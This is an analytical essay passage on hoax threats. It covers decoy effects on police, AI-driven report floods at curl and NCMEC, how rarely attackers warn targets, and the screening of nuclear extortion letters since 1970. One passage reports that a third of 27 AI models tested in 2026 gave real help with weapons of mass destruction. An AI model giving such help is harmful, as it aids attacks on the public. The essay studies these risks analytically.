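A flood of hoaxes also puts the authorities on alert, and an attacker who wants surprise would rather avoid that. The hoax threats against Oslo's mosques in 2024, for example, would have made a real attacker more likely to meet an armed officer.

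On the eve of Bloody Friday in Belfast, the manager of the Europa Hotel passed on a threat against the building. The army put six undercover soldiers there and had an explosives search team ready. The next afternoon a bomb exploded at the nearby railway station, so the threat had at least brought protection to roughly the right area. A false threat would have drawn the same soldiers and searchers to a place that didn't need them.

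Preparing a flood creates evidence, too. Investigators might find an account, payment or accomplice before the attack, which is a new risk for an attacker who had otherwise told nobody. This argument is stronger for careful attackers than for suicidal ones, who may not care what the police find afterwards. Tracing can also be slow. Kadar and Filion, the teenagers behind two of the largest phone campaigns, each made hundreds of calls before being arrested.

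The strongest argument for this view is that all emergencies in a town share the same responders. Officers sent to a hoax at a school are less available for a real attack elsewhere, whether or not the attacker gave warning. A false report of a shooting affects hospitals less than police because it produces no wounded, though a fake outbreak would affect hospitals more.

Hoaxes could provide cover for a real attack by coincidence, without anyone planning it. Suppose a town gets five hoaxes a year and each occupies most of its police for two hours. The police are then distracted for ten of the year's 8,760 hours, so an attack at a random time has about a 0.1 per cent chance of coinciding with a hoax. The chance rises to about 1 per cent with ten times as many hoaxes, and to about 11 per cent with a hundred times as many, if none overlap. The same chance applies to every assault or car crash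 that needs the police, and because these are far more common than attacks, hoaxes would coincide with them far more often.

Police can limit the damage from deliberate and accidental decoys by keeping some crews in reserve during any single incident, even when they don't know which threats are false. But if a report from a school is true, fewer officers will be on their way to help the children there.

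## Does cheaper production bring more false reports? Evidence from other review queues

The harm from hoaxes, whether they hide an attack or only delay an ambulance, depends largely on how many there are. Counts of hoax threats are too poor to show whether AI has increased the number. Better records exist for some other queues in which AI makes plausible submissions easy to produce and people still have to check each one. The most detailed records come from a small software project. Tips about child abuse provide less direct evidence.

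### Bug reports to curl

curl is free software that moves data across the internet for other programs. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, thinks there are perhaps 30 billion copies of it, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Anyone can report a vulnerability, meaning a bug that an attacker could exploit, and a team of seven maintainers assesses the reports. From 2019 the project paid a bounty for genuine ones. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 of them, as Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). It had received almost 600 reports by that September, according to his *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), so about one in seven was right.

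Only people who could read the code used to be able to write a believable vulnerability report. Chatbots let anyone write one, and some of the resulting reports were entirely made up. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg examines a report that described a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened.

| Period | Reports to curl | Share that were vulnerabilities |
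|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 2 a week | About 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | About 5% |
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | "A small fraction" |
| April and May 2026 | More than 7 a week | 15 to 16% |
| Third week of November 2026 | 8 | None |

The spring 2026 figures come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *The pressure* (2026), and the November figures come from his weekly email of 21 November 2026.

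At first, AI lowered the quality of reports without adding many. In the first half of 2025 curl received about as many reports a week as in 2024, but the share that were genuine fell by two-thirds. Stenberg classed about a fifth of the submissions as AI "slop" and suspected AI in others. But by May 2026 reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. On one Thursday that month 18 arrived within 24 hours, as many as in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026.

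By then most of the reports described real bugs. The number of real vulnerabilities reported to curl had risen from one every ten weeks (5 per cent of two reports a week) to about one a week (15 per cent of seven). Roughly another 43 per cent of the 2026 reports described a real bug that posed no security risk. In October Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that every recent report had involved AI to some extent, and that invented reports had almost disappeared since the spring. Cheaper production brought curl more reports, including a wave of false ones that mostly passed as the tools improved.

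The improvement didn't reduce the work. In 2025 each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, so a single false one could take up to 12 hours of their combined time. Some of these people had only three hours a week for curl. In his slides, Stenberg puts the work at hours to days per report and adds that better reports take longer. He also quotes an estimate from Contrast Security, a company that sells security software, for an AI scan of a large business application. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much.

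### What the maintainers tried

Some people suggested a deposit that curl would refund if a report proved correct. The average bounty was about $1,100, so a report with a 5 per cent chance of being right was worth about $55 to its sender, far more than a chatbot's answer costs. With a $60 deposit, the same report would lose its sender a dollar or two on average, while a skilled researcher who was right half the time could still expect to make over $500. The deposit would have been a costly signal, like education in Spence's example. Stenberg thought it too hostile for an open project, and neither curl nor HackerOne, the website that took in the reports, had a way to collect the money.

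Measures aimed at the sender's identity did little. HackerOne lowers the reputation of users whose reports turn out to be worthless, but they and anyone the project bans can open a new account the following week. Stenberg wrote in 2025 that even if one such user went away, there seemed to be a thousand more. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, curl also added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped somewhat.

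On 1 February 2026, curl stopped paying bounties for bug reports. Invented reports dwindled within weeks, but the total number of reports soon reached double the 2025 rate. The end of the bounty may not be the only reason quality improved, because AI tools were also improving quickly. In an informal poll, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and it is unlikely that all of those projects had cancelled a bounty that winter. Money probably mattered as well. Google later paused its own open source bounty because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, according to a headline carried by ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*.

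The team then closed the queue for July 2026, accepting vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg wrote in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that if there was an emergency, "we get to read about it in August". Few reports came in at first after the form reopened (Stenberg's weekly email, 23 August 2026), but by late October about ten a day were arriving (his email of 24 October 2026). The closure gave the maintainers a rest but had no lasting effect on the number of reports.

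Since 26 October curl has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help assess them, and has kept only the two highest severity levels private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) Stenberg accepts that each report takes as much work as before, but hopes that more people will share it. The team had discussed dismissing the least serious reports altogether, but the international catalogue of vulnerabilities has an appeals process, so somebody else could list a real flaw that curl had rejected. Because code contributions written partly with AI rose steeply, the team has also limited each contributor to two open proposals at a time, as Stenberg reported in October.

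The team has also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which makes comparisons over time harder. In November it assessed 45 claims that Anthropic, an AI company, had sent in a single email after curl signed up for its scanning service. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. One of the other four had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. Another 25 findings arrived in early December, and the team put them off until after its next release, according to Stenberg's email of 5 December 2026.

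### Child-abuse tips

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearing house for tips about child sexual abuse and passes them to police around the world. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99 per cent of them from technology companies, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*.

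The apparent 22-fold rise in one year includes 1.1 million reports from Amazon in 2025. The company had scanned the data it was collecting to train AI models and found images that matched known abuse material. AI had generated none of the images behind Amazon's earlier total of 380,000 reports. According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, nearly 80 per cent of the "generative AI" reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated abuse imagery.

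Police could do little with Amazon's reports. *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (The Star, 2026) says child safety officials complained that the company had not said where the images came from, which might stop police from finding the perpetrators. An NCMEC official called the reports "inactionable". Amazon told Engadget that scanning training data cannot yield the detail that its consumer products can (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*).

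Excluding Amazon's reports, about 400,000 AI-linked reports remain, six times the 2024 total. More than 182,000 of them concerned offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. Because these are mostly reports of real crimes, they are weak evidence on whether AI encourages people to lie. The data are more useful for showing how reporting rules can raise a count. Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323 per cent in 2025, partly because a 2024 law had begun to require companies to send them. A count of hoax threats could rise in the same way if a government required emergency centres to report every one.

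Across the whole queue, NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as referrals, which give police enough to act on, and 4.5 million as informational, because they lacked detail or concerned images that many people had already reported. It marked about 53,000 as urgent, roughly one in 400. Much of the work of checking reports is looking at the files. Analysts review an image at least three times before they add its digital fingerprint to a shared list. Software can then recognise every copy, which saves much work because fewer than half of the images that companies sent in 2025 were unique. A newly generated image has no fingerprint on the list, so somebody has to look at it.

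To get better reports, NCMEC told companies when theirs were inadequate and publicly named the worst companies. It saw significant improvements from Amazon and two others in early 2026. But the five companies that send more than three-quarters of all the reports have reputations to protect, which gives them a reason to improve that an anonymous hoaxer lacks.

### How far the comparison goes

People who send curl worthless reports usually want a reward or believe the report, and Stenberg thought many of them were sincerely trying to help. They risk only an account they can replace in minutes, so the work of writing a report was nearly all that discouraged them, and AI removed most of that work. The work of writing a threat was only a small part of what discouraged hoaxers who fear prison. AI should therefore increase bug reports by more than it increases hoaxes, and a rise of four to five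 times is probably too high an estimate for hoaxers the police can reach. It is a better estimate for hoaxers abroad who have little to fear.

Most emergency centres could handle even a rise of that size if it were spread evenly over time. But curl's reports came in bursts, from ten a day in October to eight a week in November. Its maintainers could leave a batch until later, while a dispatcher has to answer each call as it comes.

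The recovery in quality is unlikely to carry over to hoax threats. More of the AI bug reports were true because better tools found more real bugs, but a better tool can make a false bomb threat more convincing without making it true. Many of the AI reports to curl also include a "reproducer", a short program that triggers the bug, which a maintainer can run to check the claim. A hoaxer can't supply anything like that. Bugs may also run out eventually, as Stenberg expects when he says the wave will probably slow down, but hoaxers can always make up more threats.

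Most of the remedies don't carry over either. An emergency line can't close for July, and it can't charge a deposit, because a frightened witness might hang up. A cap on calls from one number would block a caller who rings back to say that the gunman has moved, and hoaxers fake their numbers anyway. Email providers and social media companies, however, can limit how many messages a new account sends. Refusing to pay extortionists is comparable to ending curl's bounty, but it won't stop hoaxers who only want disruption.

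More detailed reports still take longer to check, as they do in other review queues. If AI gives every hoax a floor plan, a photograph and a consistent story, each threat may take more work to assess even if the number of threats doesn't grow.

### A count that would settle it

The right measure would be the monthly number of hoax threats at a fixed group of emergency centres, counted under one definition from well before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to the present. Centres have filed hoaxes under many headings, so researchers would have to reclassify a sample of old logs and recordings. India's figures for airline threats since 2020 are the closest available, but they cover only one country and one kind of target.

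A hundred centres might be enough to detect a large change in the number of swatting calls. If each centre received three a year, together they would record about 300. If the calls were independent, chance would typically move that total by about 17 (the square root of 300), or 6 per cent. But hoaxers often ring many places in one campaign. If each campaign reached ten of the centres, the 300 calls would come from only 30 campaigns, and chance would typically move the total by about 55, or 18 per cent. The centres could still detect a doubling, but a 20 per cent rise could easily be due to chance.

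The share of hoaxes that use AI would be a poor measure of whether cheaper production brings more false reports. At curl that share has reached 100 per cent, and it would have done so even if the number of reports had stayed flat. The share is also hard to measure because labels are unreliable. Between 2023 and 2025 companies marked about 11,000 of the images and videos they sent to NCMEC as AI-generated, while NCMEC's own staff identified more than 158,000.

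A rising total could still have another cause, such as a war or a craze among teenagers. To narrow this down, researchers could count live phone calls separately from bulk email and record how many hoaxes police trace to each offender. Email hoaxes were almost free before AI, so a rise mainly in phone calls, with more of them per offender, would point to AI, while a rise in both kinds would point towards a change in motive.

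## Do people who plan mass killing announce it?

A flood of hoaxes can hide a real warning only if someone has given one. Researchers have found that people who go on to attack seldom threaten the target directly, but about two-thirds have said or written something alarming beforehand.

### Making a threat and posing one

A person makes a threat by saying that he will do harm, even if he is a hoaxer with no plan to do it. He poses a threat if he means to do harm and is getting ready, whether or not he has said anything, so an assassin who keeps quiet still poses one.

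*Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) lists as a myth the idea that people who make direct threats are the most likely to attack. The evidence comes from the US Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project, which covered all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent American between 1949 and 1996. The researchers gathered court, medical and other records on each person and interviewed 24 of them.

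Forty-three of the 83 were assassins or attackers, and none of them had sent the target a direct threat. Fewer than a tenth of the whole group had directly threatened the target or the police. But two-thirds of the group had said or written something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

One of the guide's examples shows how indirectly a warning can reach the police. A man who went to fix a woman's toilet noticed that posters of a film actor covered her walls. Weeks later, another tenant told him the woman had said that she and the actor would "both be dead in a week". When he read that the actor was coming to town, he called the police, although the woman had not threatened anyone directly.

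The attackers' motives help explain their silence. Many wanted fame, revenge or attention for a grievance, and some hoped the police would kill them. They needed to get close to the target, and a threat would have brought more guards. Schelling, by contrast, describes a threatener who hopes the threat will work so that he doesn't have to carry it out.

Studies of attackers may understate how often people who plan attacks make threats. They leave out people whom police stopped early, and police may have stopped some of them because they made threats, as Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge. Suppose that 200 people plan attacks and half of them threaten the target. If police stop 95 of the 100 who make threats but only 10 of the 100 who don't, 95 people go on to attack. Only five of those attackers, or about one in 20, made a threat, although half of the planners did.

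That could explain some of the result, but probably not all. Even if police were that effective, there would be only about a one in ten chance that none of the 43 attackers in a sample had made a threat. So the study is good evidence that someone who makes no threat may be dangerous, but weaker evidence that someone who does make one is harmless.

The Secret Service still has to look at the threats. SAN's *The Secret Service has a new problem* (2026) reports that the agency had investigated about 10,000 threats against government officials in 2026, 40 per cent more than a year earlier. There have been at least three attempts on President Trump's life since 2024. Even if all three would-be assassins had threatened him first, in the same year, they would make up only about one in 3,300 of those cases.

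Some threats include evidence. In 1988 an anonymous writer told a presidential candidate to leave the race, claimed to have stood within range of him with a gun, and enclosed three photographs of the rally. Investigators worked out that the photographer had been within about 100 feet, though the pictures couldn't prove that he had a gun.

### What mass attackers tell other people

Assassins are an unusual group, so the findings might not apply to people who attack crowds. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks by 180 people in the United States from 2016 to 2020. Each attack killed or injured at least three people.

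| What the attacker had communicated beforehand | Attackers | Share of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Something threatening or otherwise concerning | 119 | 66% |
| A threat to harm somebody | 76 | 42% |
| A threat towards the eventual target | 41 | 23% |
| A threat towards the target that said where | 16 | 9% |
| A threat towards the target that said when | 14 | 8% |

The figure of 41 attackers in the third row doesn't contradict the earlier study, because the two studies measured different things. A threat "towards" the target includes one against a whole group, such as classmates or police officers, and the attacker may have made it to somebody else. So at most 41 attackers warned their victims, and the number could be much lower.

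O'Toole's rule that a detailed threat is more serious also needs qualifying, because most of these attackers gave no time or place. Detail may still raise the odds that a threat is real, but an overloaded assessor who kept only the specific threats would discard most of the real ones.

Relatives had seen or heard concerning communications from 73 attackers. Seventy-one had alarmed people who barely knew them, including strangers online, bystanders and officials. One attacker told friends online that he would kill his father and attack a school the next day, and gave them the exact time he would leave home. Another posted "I'm going in" five minutes before he attacked a synagogue.

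For more than half of the 119, though, the first such communication came over two years before the attack. A remark made that early is hard to tell from ordinary anger, and most people who alarm others in these ways never attack anyone. The Secret Service therefore wants assessors to look at a person's whole history rather than wait for a threat. The U.S. Secret Service (2025) describes a gunman at a First Baptist Church, identified only as DK, who showed most of the 20 themes that its 2024 guide for police lists as frequent in attackers' backgrounds, including domestic violence.

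People who plan violence at schools also tend to tell friends rather than the authorities. Federal officials recorded 1,055 bombs on American school premises between January 1990 and February 2002, and only 14 came with a warning to the school or another authority, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Problem of Bomb Threats in Schools*. In a Secret Service study of 37 school attacks, most of the attackers had told another young person that something would happen, but that person told an adult in only two cases.

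The 14 warnings also cast doubt on an insurer's claim, which the Center repeats, that 5 to 10 per cent of bomb threats involve real bombs. One Maryland school district received 150 bomb threats in a year. At 5 per cent, seven or eight of those would have involved real bombs, which is about half the number of bombs with warnings that officials recorded nationwide in 12 years. Unless the records are very incomplete, the true share for schools must be far lower.

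When a friend does speak up, it seems to help a great deal. In earlier Secret Service research, 82 per cent of the averted school plots came to light because someone reported what the plotter had been saying.

### Groups that warn and groups that hoax

Lone attackers rarely have a reason to warn anyone, but some armed groups do. Before the IRA bombed Bishopsgate in London in 1993, it made nine phone calls that gave police 45 minutes to clear the area. It also gave a warning before its 1996 bombing in Manchester.

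Brown compared groups that gave warnings with similar groups that did not. ETA and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka both wanted a separate state, but only ETA gave warnings. Of two Marxist groups that tried to overthrow Peru's government, the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement gave warnings and the Shining Path did not. Mahoney (2021), reviewing Brown's book *Force of Words*, explains that the Túpac Amaru group operated mainly in cities and needed support from the people there, while the Shining Path was a rural organisation that used terror to control civilians.

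*Correlates of Warning* (2020) found the same pattern in a much larger sample of 12,235 bombings by 131 groups. Warnings were most common from groups that fought democracies and held no territory, and religion made no significant difference. Ignoring a group's calls is therefore riskier for police if the group depends on local goodwill.

Groups that give truthful warnings may also give false ones. A former IRA member told Brown that by adding hoaxes "you would treble the effect of just planting one bomb". That works only if police believe the hoaxes, so a group may first need to have carried out some real attacks.

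Tishler tested this idea in Perspectives on Terrorism by looking for combinations of traits that reliably went with hoaxing among the 81 groups, 23 of which had used a hoax. Every group with no religious element in its ideology, no hierarchy and more than three serious attacks had hoaxed at least once. Groups with three or fewer serious attacks and certain other traits tended never to hoax. This fits the view that hoaxes depend on a group's reputation.

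It isn't strong evidence, however. The combination accounts for only seven of the 23 hoaxing groups, and the pattern disappears without the five that campaigned on animal rights, the environment or abortion. Tishler also chose the cut-off of three attacks because it suited the data.

Tishler's profile of groups that never hoax covers more cases. By her figures, it picks out about 48 groups, of which 44 (92 per cent) had never hoaxed. But 72 per cent of the whole sample had never hoaxed, so the profile improves on that base rate by 20 percentage points. Tishler concludes that police should always take the activities of such groups very seriously. That is sensible if police know who is making the threat, but a hoaxer can use any group's name, and a language model given the group's old statements can imitate their style.

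### Boasts and attacks with unconventional weapons

In November 2001 Osama bin Laden told a Pakistani journalist that al-Qaeda had chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. He had also claimed to have material for a nuclear bomb, which was almost certainly false; al-Qaeda had probably bought radioactive waste. Two months before that interview, al-Qaeda had carried out the September 11 attacks without announcing when or where they would happen. The CIA's repeated warnings to the White House that spring and summer came from intelligence work rather than from al-Qaeda.

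Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, also kept quiet about a weapon it really had. It had recruited scientists and collected hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers. On 20 March 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway without warning the passengers, and killed 13 people. A flood of hoax calls that morning could not have hidden a real warning from Aum, because there was none, but it could have slowed the ambulances.

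The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are hard to classify because the warning came with the attack. The letters sent to members of Congress named the anthrax inside, which was too late to prevent exposure but told the recipients what to treat. The letters contained Islamist slogans, but the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an American government scientist who worked on biological weapons. Anyone could copy the wording, so laboratory testing was needed to tell a hoax from a real anthrax letter.

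Most other attempts at such weapons have killed few people or none. Militants who tried to make ricin, a poison from castor beans, in Britain, Germany and India never used it. Al-Qaeda in Iraq put chlorine in bombs in 2006 and 2007, but the victims died from the blasts. The Islamic State, which taxed a population larger than New York City's, made only weak mustard gas. Guns and vehicles have killed far more reliably. A gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, and a man with a truck killed 14 in New Orleans in 2025.

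Assessors have been able to dismiss many threats as infeasible because of this record, as with O'Toole's student and his plutonium. That may become harder for biological threats. When the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism questioned 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction in 2026, a third of them gave real help with making a weapon or planning an attack. Someone with that help would still be far from having a working pathogen. But if AI lets more people build one, an unknown sender's claim to have done so will deserve more attention than it used to, while AI also makes that claim easier to fake.

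### Where a flood would bury something

A flood of false threats to public figures or schools would waste a lot of police time but hide few real ones, because attackers rarely send threats. Coded bomb warnings are an exception, since missing one can leave people inside a building with a bomb. But these warnings come from a small number of organised groups, and the codes exist to distinguish real calls from pranks.

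Tips from people who know the attacker are the most valuable thing a flood of hoax threats could bury. Somebody had reported 42 per cent of the 180 mass attackers, at some point, to a person in a position to respond. A flood could have buried reports about at most that 42 per cent, because the other 58 per cent had no known report. This limit is generous, since some of the reports went to employers, landlords or schools, which a flood of messages to the police wouldn't affect.

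If hoaxers sent thousands of AI-written tips about named people, police would miss some real attackers by following up only on people about whom they, a school, an employer or a clinic already had concerns. Of the 136 attackers who had alarmed anybody or said something concerning, 41 per cent had done so only among family, friends, neighbours or people online.

Even without a flood of hoaxes, police don't follow up on some tips. Weeks before a gunman killed 23 people at a superstore in August 2019, his mother called the police, worried that he had bought a rifle, according to the family's lawyers. She didn't say that he had threatened anyone, and the officer took no names and told her that her son owned the gun legally. False tips can also do great harm when officials believe them. Defectors' false stories about Iraq's weapons helped bring about the 2003 invasion, and some 200,000 Iraqi civilians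 died in the war that followed.

Extortionists have to send a message, and they have to reveal more in it than other people who make threats. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of a pupil who writes that a bomb will go off in the cafeteria at noon unless the school puts back its vending machines. Naming that condition narrows the list of suspects. Similarly, an extortionist who wants money has to say where to send it. If a real demand gets lost among hoaxes, the extortionist can send it again before his deadline, and each new message gives investigators another chance to trace him. By contrast, a mother who calls the police with a concern may not call again if they tell her nothing is wrong.

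## Can threats be screened without a full response? Nuclear extortion since 1970

Extortionists have sent nuclear threats to American officials and companies since 1970, and nearly all have been hoaxes. Searching a city for every supposed bomb would be slow and very expensive, so the government built a system for assessing the letters first. That system's record is probably the best evidence on how much an assessor can learn from a threat before a search begins.

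### Orlando, Boston and Union Oil

In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, had no protocol for a nuclear bomb threat. The Orlando boy typed his first note in red and claimed to have hidden a "nuclear fission device" that used uranium-235. According to Reed, the science in it was garbled. But he followed it with a handwritten note and a drawing of the device, which an expert judged roughly accurate. The police had no agreed way to weigh the drawing against the errors in the first note.

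Investigators solved the case without any physics. The return address on the second note was an abandoned house. Neighbours said a boy sometimes came to mow the lawn. His handwriting was identical to the note's. The expert may have been right about the drawing, but it showed only that a 14-year-old could draw a bomb. He did so half a century before a chatbot could have helped him.

Other hoaxers followed, including one who threatened Chicago in March 1973, according to Gizmodo. Fred Jessen of Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, responded by setting up Project Warmspot, which equipped a van with radiation detectors.

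In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston unless someone left $200,000 at a particular spot. Officials told William Chambers, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to put together a search team. There was no bomb, but two Energy Department officials call the operation a debacle in a 2023 account for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The scientists and their equipment landed at different airports, and the team had no power drills to fit the detectors into its rented vans.

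That November the Commission made its Nevada office responsible for finding lost or stolen nuclear weapons and responding to nuclear bomb threats. The directive led to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, or NEST (Richelson 2009, *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*), though Reed dates the team's founding to a year later. Its members worked their regular jobs at the weapons laboratories except during a crisis. The government didn't publicly acknowledge the team until 1977.

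One of NEST's early deployments was to southern California. On 3 November 1975, someone signing himself "Fision" wrote to the president of Union Oil, claiming to have hidden a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, on its property. He wanted $100,000. Forty NEST members searched for three days before concluding that the threat was a hoax, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit*. Some carried their detectors in briefcases to avoid alarming people. The FBI caught the writer, who went to prison.

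An extortionist who demanded $30 million from New York the same year was more worrying. He enclosed a drawing, and investigators thought that whoever made it had "more than a passing acquaintance with nuclear physics". The FBI left a dummy ransom at the drop site. Nobody collected it, and nobody heard from the writer again.

### Judging the letter first

A search like the one at Union Oil took about 120 days of specialists' time. In 1977 the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, paid for a project to find out which threat letters warranted a search. The project brought together specialists from Livermore, Los Alamos, the Syracuse Research Corporation and RAND, a policy research organisation. The following year Jessen set up a permanent credibility assessment programme at Livermore.

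The programme gives each threat to two teams, which apply the tests of resolve, feasibility and practicality and check each other's conclusions. They then advise officials on whether to send anyone.

A second team can catch real threats that the first one misses. Suppose that each team wrongly dismisses one real threat in ten, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If officials respond whenever either team is worried, they miss only one real threat in a hundred, but they also make more wasted searches. If each team is fooled by a fifth of the hoaxes, officials will respond to 36 per cent of them. They could cut that to 4 per cent by responding only when both teams are worried, but they would then miss 19 per cent of the real threats. Reed doesn't describe how the programme settles disagreements, but with a nuclear bomb at stake, responding when either team is worried seems the natural rule.

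Assessors also studied the writer's language. The psycholinguist Murray Miron, who advised NEST, and the FBI agent John Douglas described the method in a 1979 article in the FBI's bulletin. An operator typed the message into a computer, which looked up each word in a "threat dictionary" of more than 250,000 words in over 350 categories. The computer also counted misspellings, punctuation marks and types of sentence, compared the message with records drawn from 15 million words of ordinary English, and flagged anything unusual. A writer's unusual habits made up a "signature" that analysts could look for in other letters.

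In one case, a letter threatening a flight from New York to Geneva ended with nine three-digit numbers. Miron concluded that the writer was a German-born man of at least 50 who had left a clue to his identity. The first three numbers began with 6, 2 and 9, the positions of F, B and I in the alphabet. With a further key, analysts read the next part as "I'm JK JK". One passenger matched the profile and some of the initials, and had signed similar letters in 1969, according to records.

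The signed letters are much better evidence than the decoding, because an analyst who can choose the key has some freedom in what he finds. In another case, Miron's analysis helped the Los Angeles police narrow a search from 7,000 officers to five.

American courts disagreed about whether to admit Miron's analysis. In 1977 a federal judge in Colorado refused to let a jury hear it, and prosecutors dropped the case because they had little other evidence. Eight months later a judge in Virginia allowed it, but in that case the FBI had already used handwriting to tie three of the four letters to one writer, so Miron's analysis was needed only to link the fourth.

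Most of these successes were in identifying who wrote a message. NEST also needed to know whether the writer had a bomb, and Miron and Douglas gave no figures for how often their method distinguished hoaxes from threats that were carried out. They acknowledged that the technique was still developing and had limited uses.

RAND's *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985) came out of the Livermore project. Stylistic analysis means studying how a message is written as well as what its writer claims. Deciding whether a threat was credible was among NEST's "thorniest problems", according to background on the paper from The Black Vault, an archive of government documents. The project's assessments guided the decision to deploy and provided the team's first instructions in the field, where it might have to help the FBI find or negotiate with the extortionist. A good profile of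 the writer is valuable in that fieldwork even if it can't settle whether he is bluffing.

### The extortionist who had uranium

The programme's best-documented real case came in January 1979. The manager of a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, arrived at work on a Monday and found a letter and a sample of uranium powder at his office door. The writer said he had two containers of the powder and gave their serial numbers and weight. He wanted $100,000 by Thursday.

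He threatened to send samples to newspaper editors, senators and anti-nuclear groups if he didn't get the money. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Investigation Report No. 70-1113/79-04* (1979), he then threatened to scatter one container of powder through a large American city, and the other through a second city unless he received another $100,000. The powder was low-enriched uranium, which is used as reactor fuel and can't produce a nuclear explosion, so he didn't claim to have a bomb.

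The manager checked the serial numbers, which were genuine, and found that the containers were missing. *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident* (Hendry, 1980) reports that General Electric's accounting had shown they were missing and prompted an investigation before the letter arrived.

Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *One Hour Technical and Operational Assessment* (1979) judged the threat "real". The assessors had high confidence in the operational side of that judgement and moderate confidence in the technical side. Their main reasons were the missing containers and the sample. They also thought the demand was low, and that the writer was probably a plant employee acting alone for money. He could plainly deliver more samples, since he had already delivered one. (A vial soon reached the local newspaper too, with a skull and crossbones drawn on it in red.)

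Miron and the NEST scientists correctly inferred that the writer worked at the plant and had no technical training. On Thursday the FBI arrested a temporary worker, who led agents to the cans in a nearby field. He received a 15-year sentence for extortion (Wolf, 1981, *Cornerback Security*).

He had stolen the uranium in about an hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979) reports that he got through the gate on a Friday night by showing his Florida driving licence, which had a blue background like that of the badge he thought he needed. He used his own key to enter the laboratory where he worked, found a faulty door ajar, and wheeled the cans to his car on a hand cart. An assessor who expected a real nuclear extortionist to sound like a physicist would have misjudged him.

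The sample and the missing containers met signalling theory's requirement for a convincing threat, because a bluffer could not have produced them. The day after the arrest, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-02, Attempted Extortion* (1979) warned other plants that the case might encourage imitators. As of 1986, the case was still the only known extortion that involved radioactive material.

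### How many threats, and how many searches

Published counts of the threats vary, partly because they cover different periods. Richelson listed 103 nuclear extortion events between 1970 and 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Time's article *Nuclear Ninjas* gave a similar figure in January 1996 but a much higher number of deployments than Richelson did.

| Source | Period | Threats | NEST deployments |
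|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Up to August 1986 | More than 70 | 20 |
| Federation of American Scientists | 1970–1993 | 103 | Not given |
| Richelson | 1974–1996 | More than 100 | About 12 |
| Time | 1975–January 1996 | 110 | About 30 |
| Reed | 1970–2012 | About 350 | Not given |

Sources give 20 deployments by 1986 but only a dozen by 1996, so they must be counting different things. Some may include occasions when NEST prepared to deploy but didn't. Depending on the source, the team deployed for between an eighth and just under a third of the threats. Officials haven't clarified this. The Los Angeles Times' *An Elite NEST to Protect Against the Ultimate Terrorist Weapon* quotes one who said there had been threats and responses, but "how we have resolved them I won't say".

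Reed's total works out at about eight threats a year, but the earlier counts suggest about four a year up to 1993. If all the counts used the same definition, there were about 13 a year after that. The increase might be real, or it might come from Reed's wider definition, which includes threats to attack reactors.

The test of the screening is whether it identifies real threats. The fact that nobody has set off a nuclear bomb that the assessors had dismissed is little evidence that it works, because they would have been right nearly every time if they had thrown every letter away unread. The screening did identify the real threat at Wilmington, where the evidence included a vial of uranium, but there is hardly any evidence on how it would do with a real threat that came as a letter alone.

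### What a language model takes away

A language model could have corrected the Orlando boy's physics and the spelling of "Fision". It could also remove any hint of the writer's age, education or native language from a letter. Assessors would lose some useful clues, but probably fewer than it seems.

The technical quality of a threat was already a poor guide to whether it was real. The threats in Orlando and New York came with good drawings but no known bomb. In 1980, an extortionist left a bomb in Harvey's casino near Lake Tahoe with a note that demanded $3 million and misspelled the Richter scale. The bomb contained about 1,000 pounds of dynamite and was the most complex homemade explosive anyone had found in the United States. It went off when technicians tried to disarm it, wrecking much of the building, though nobody was hurt.

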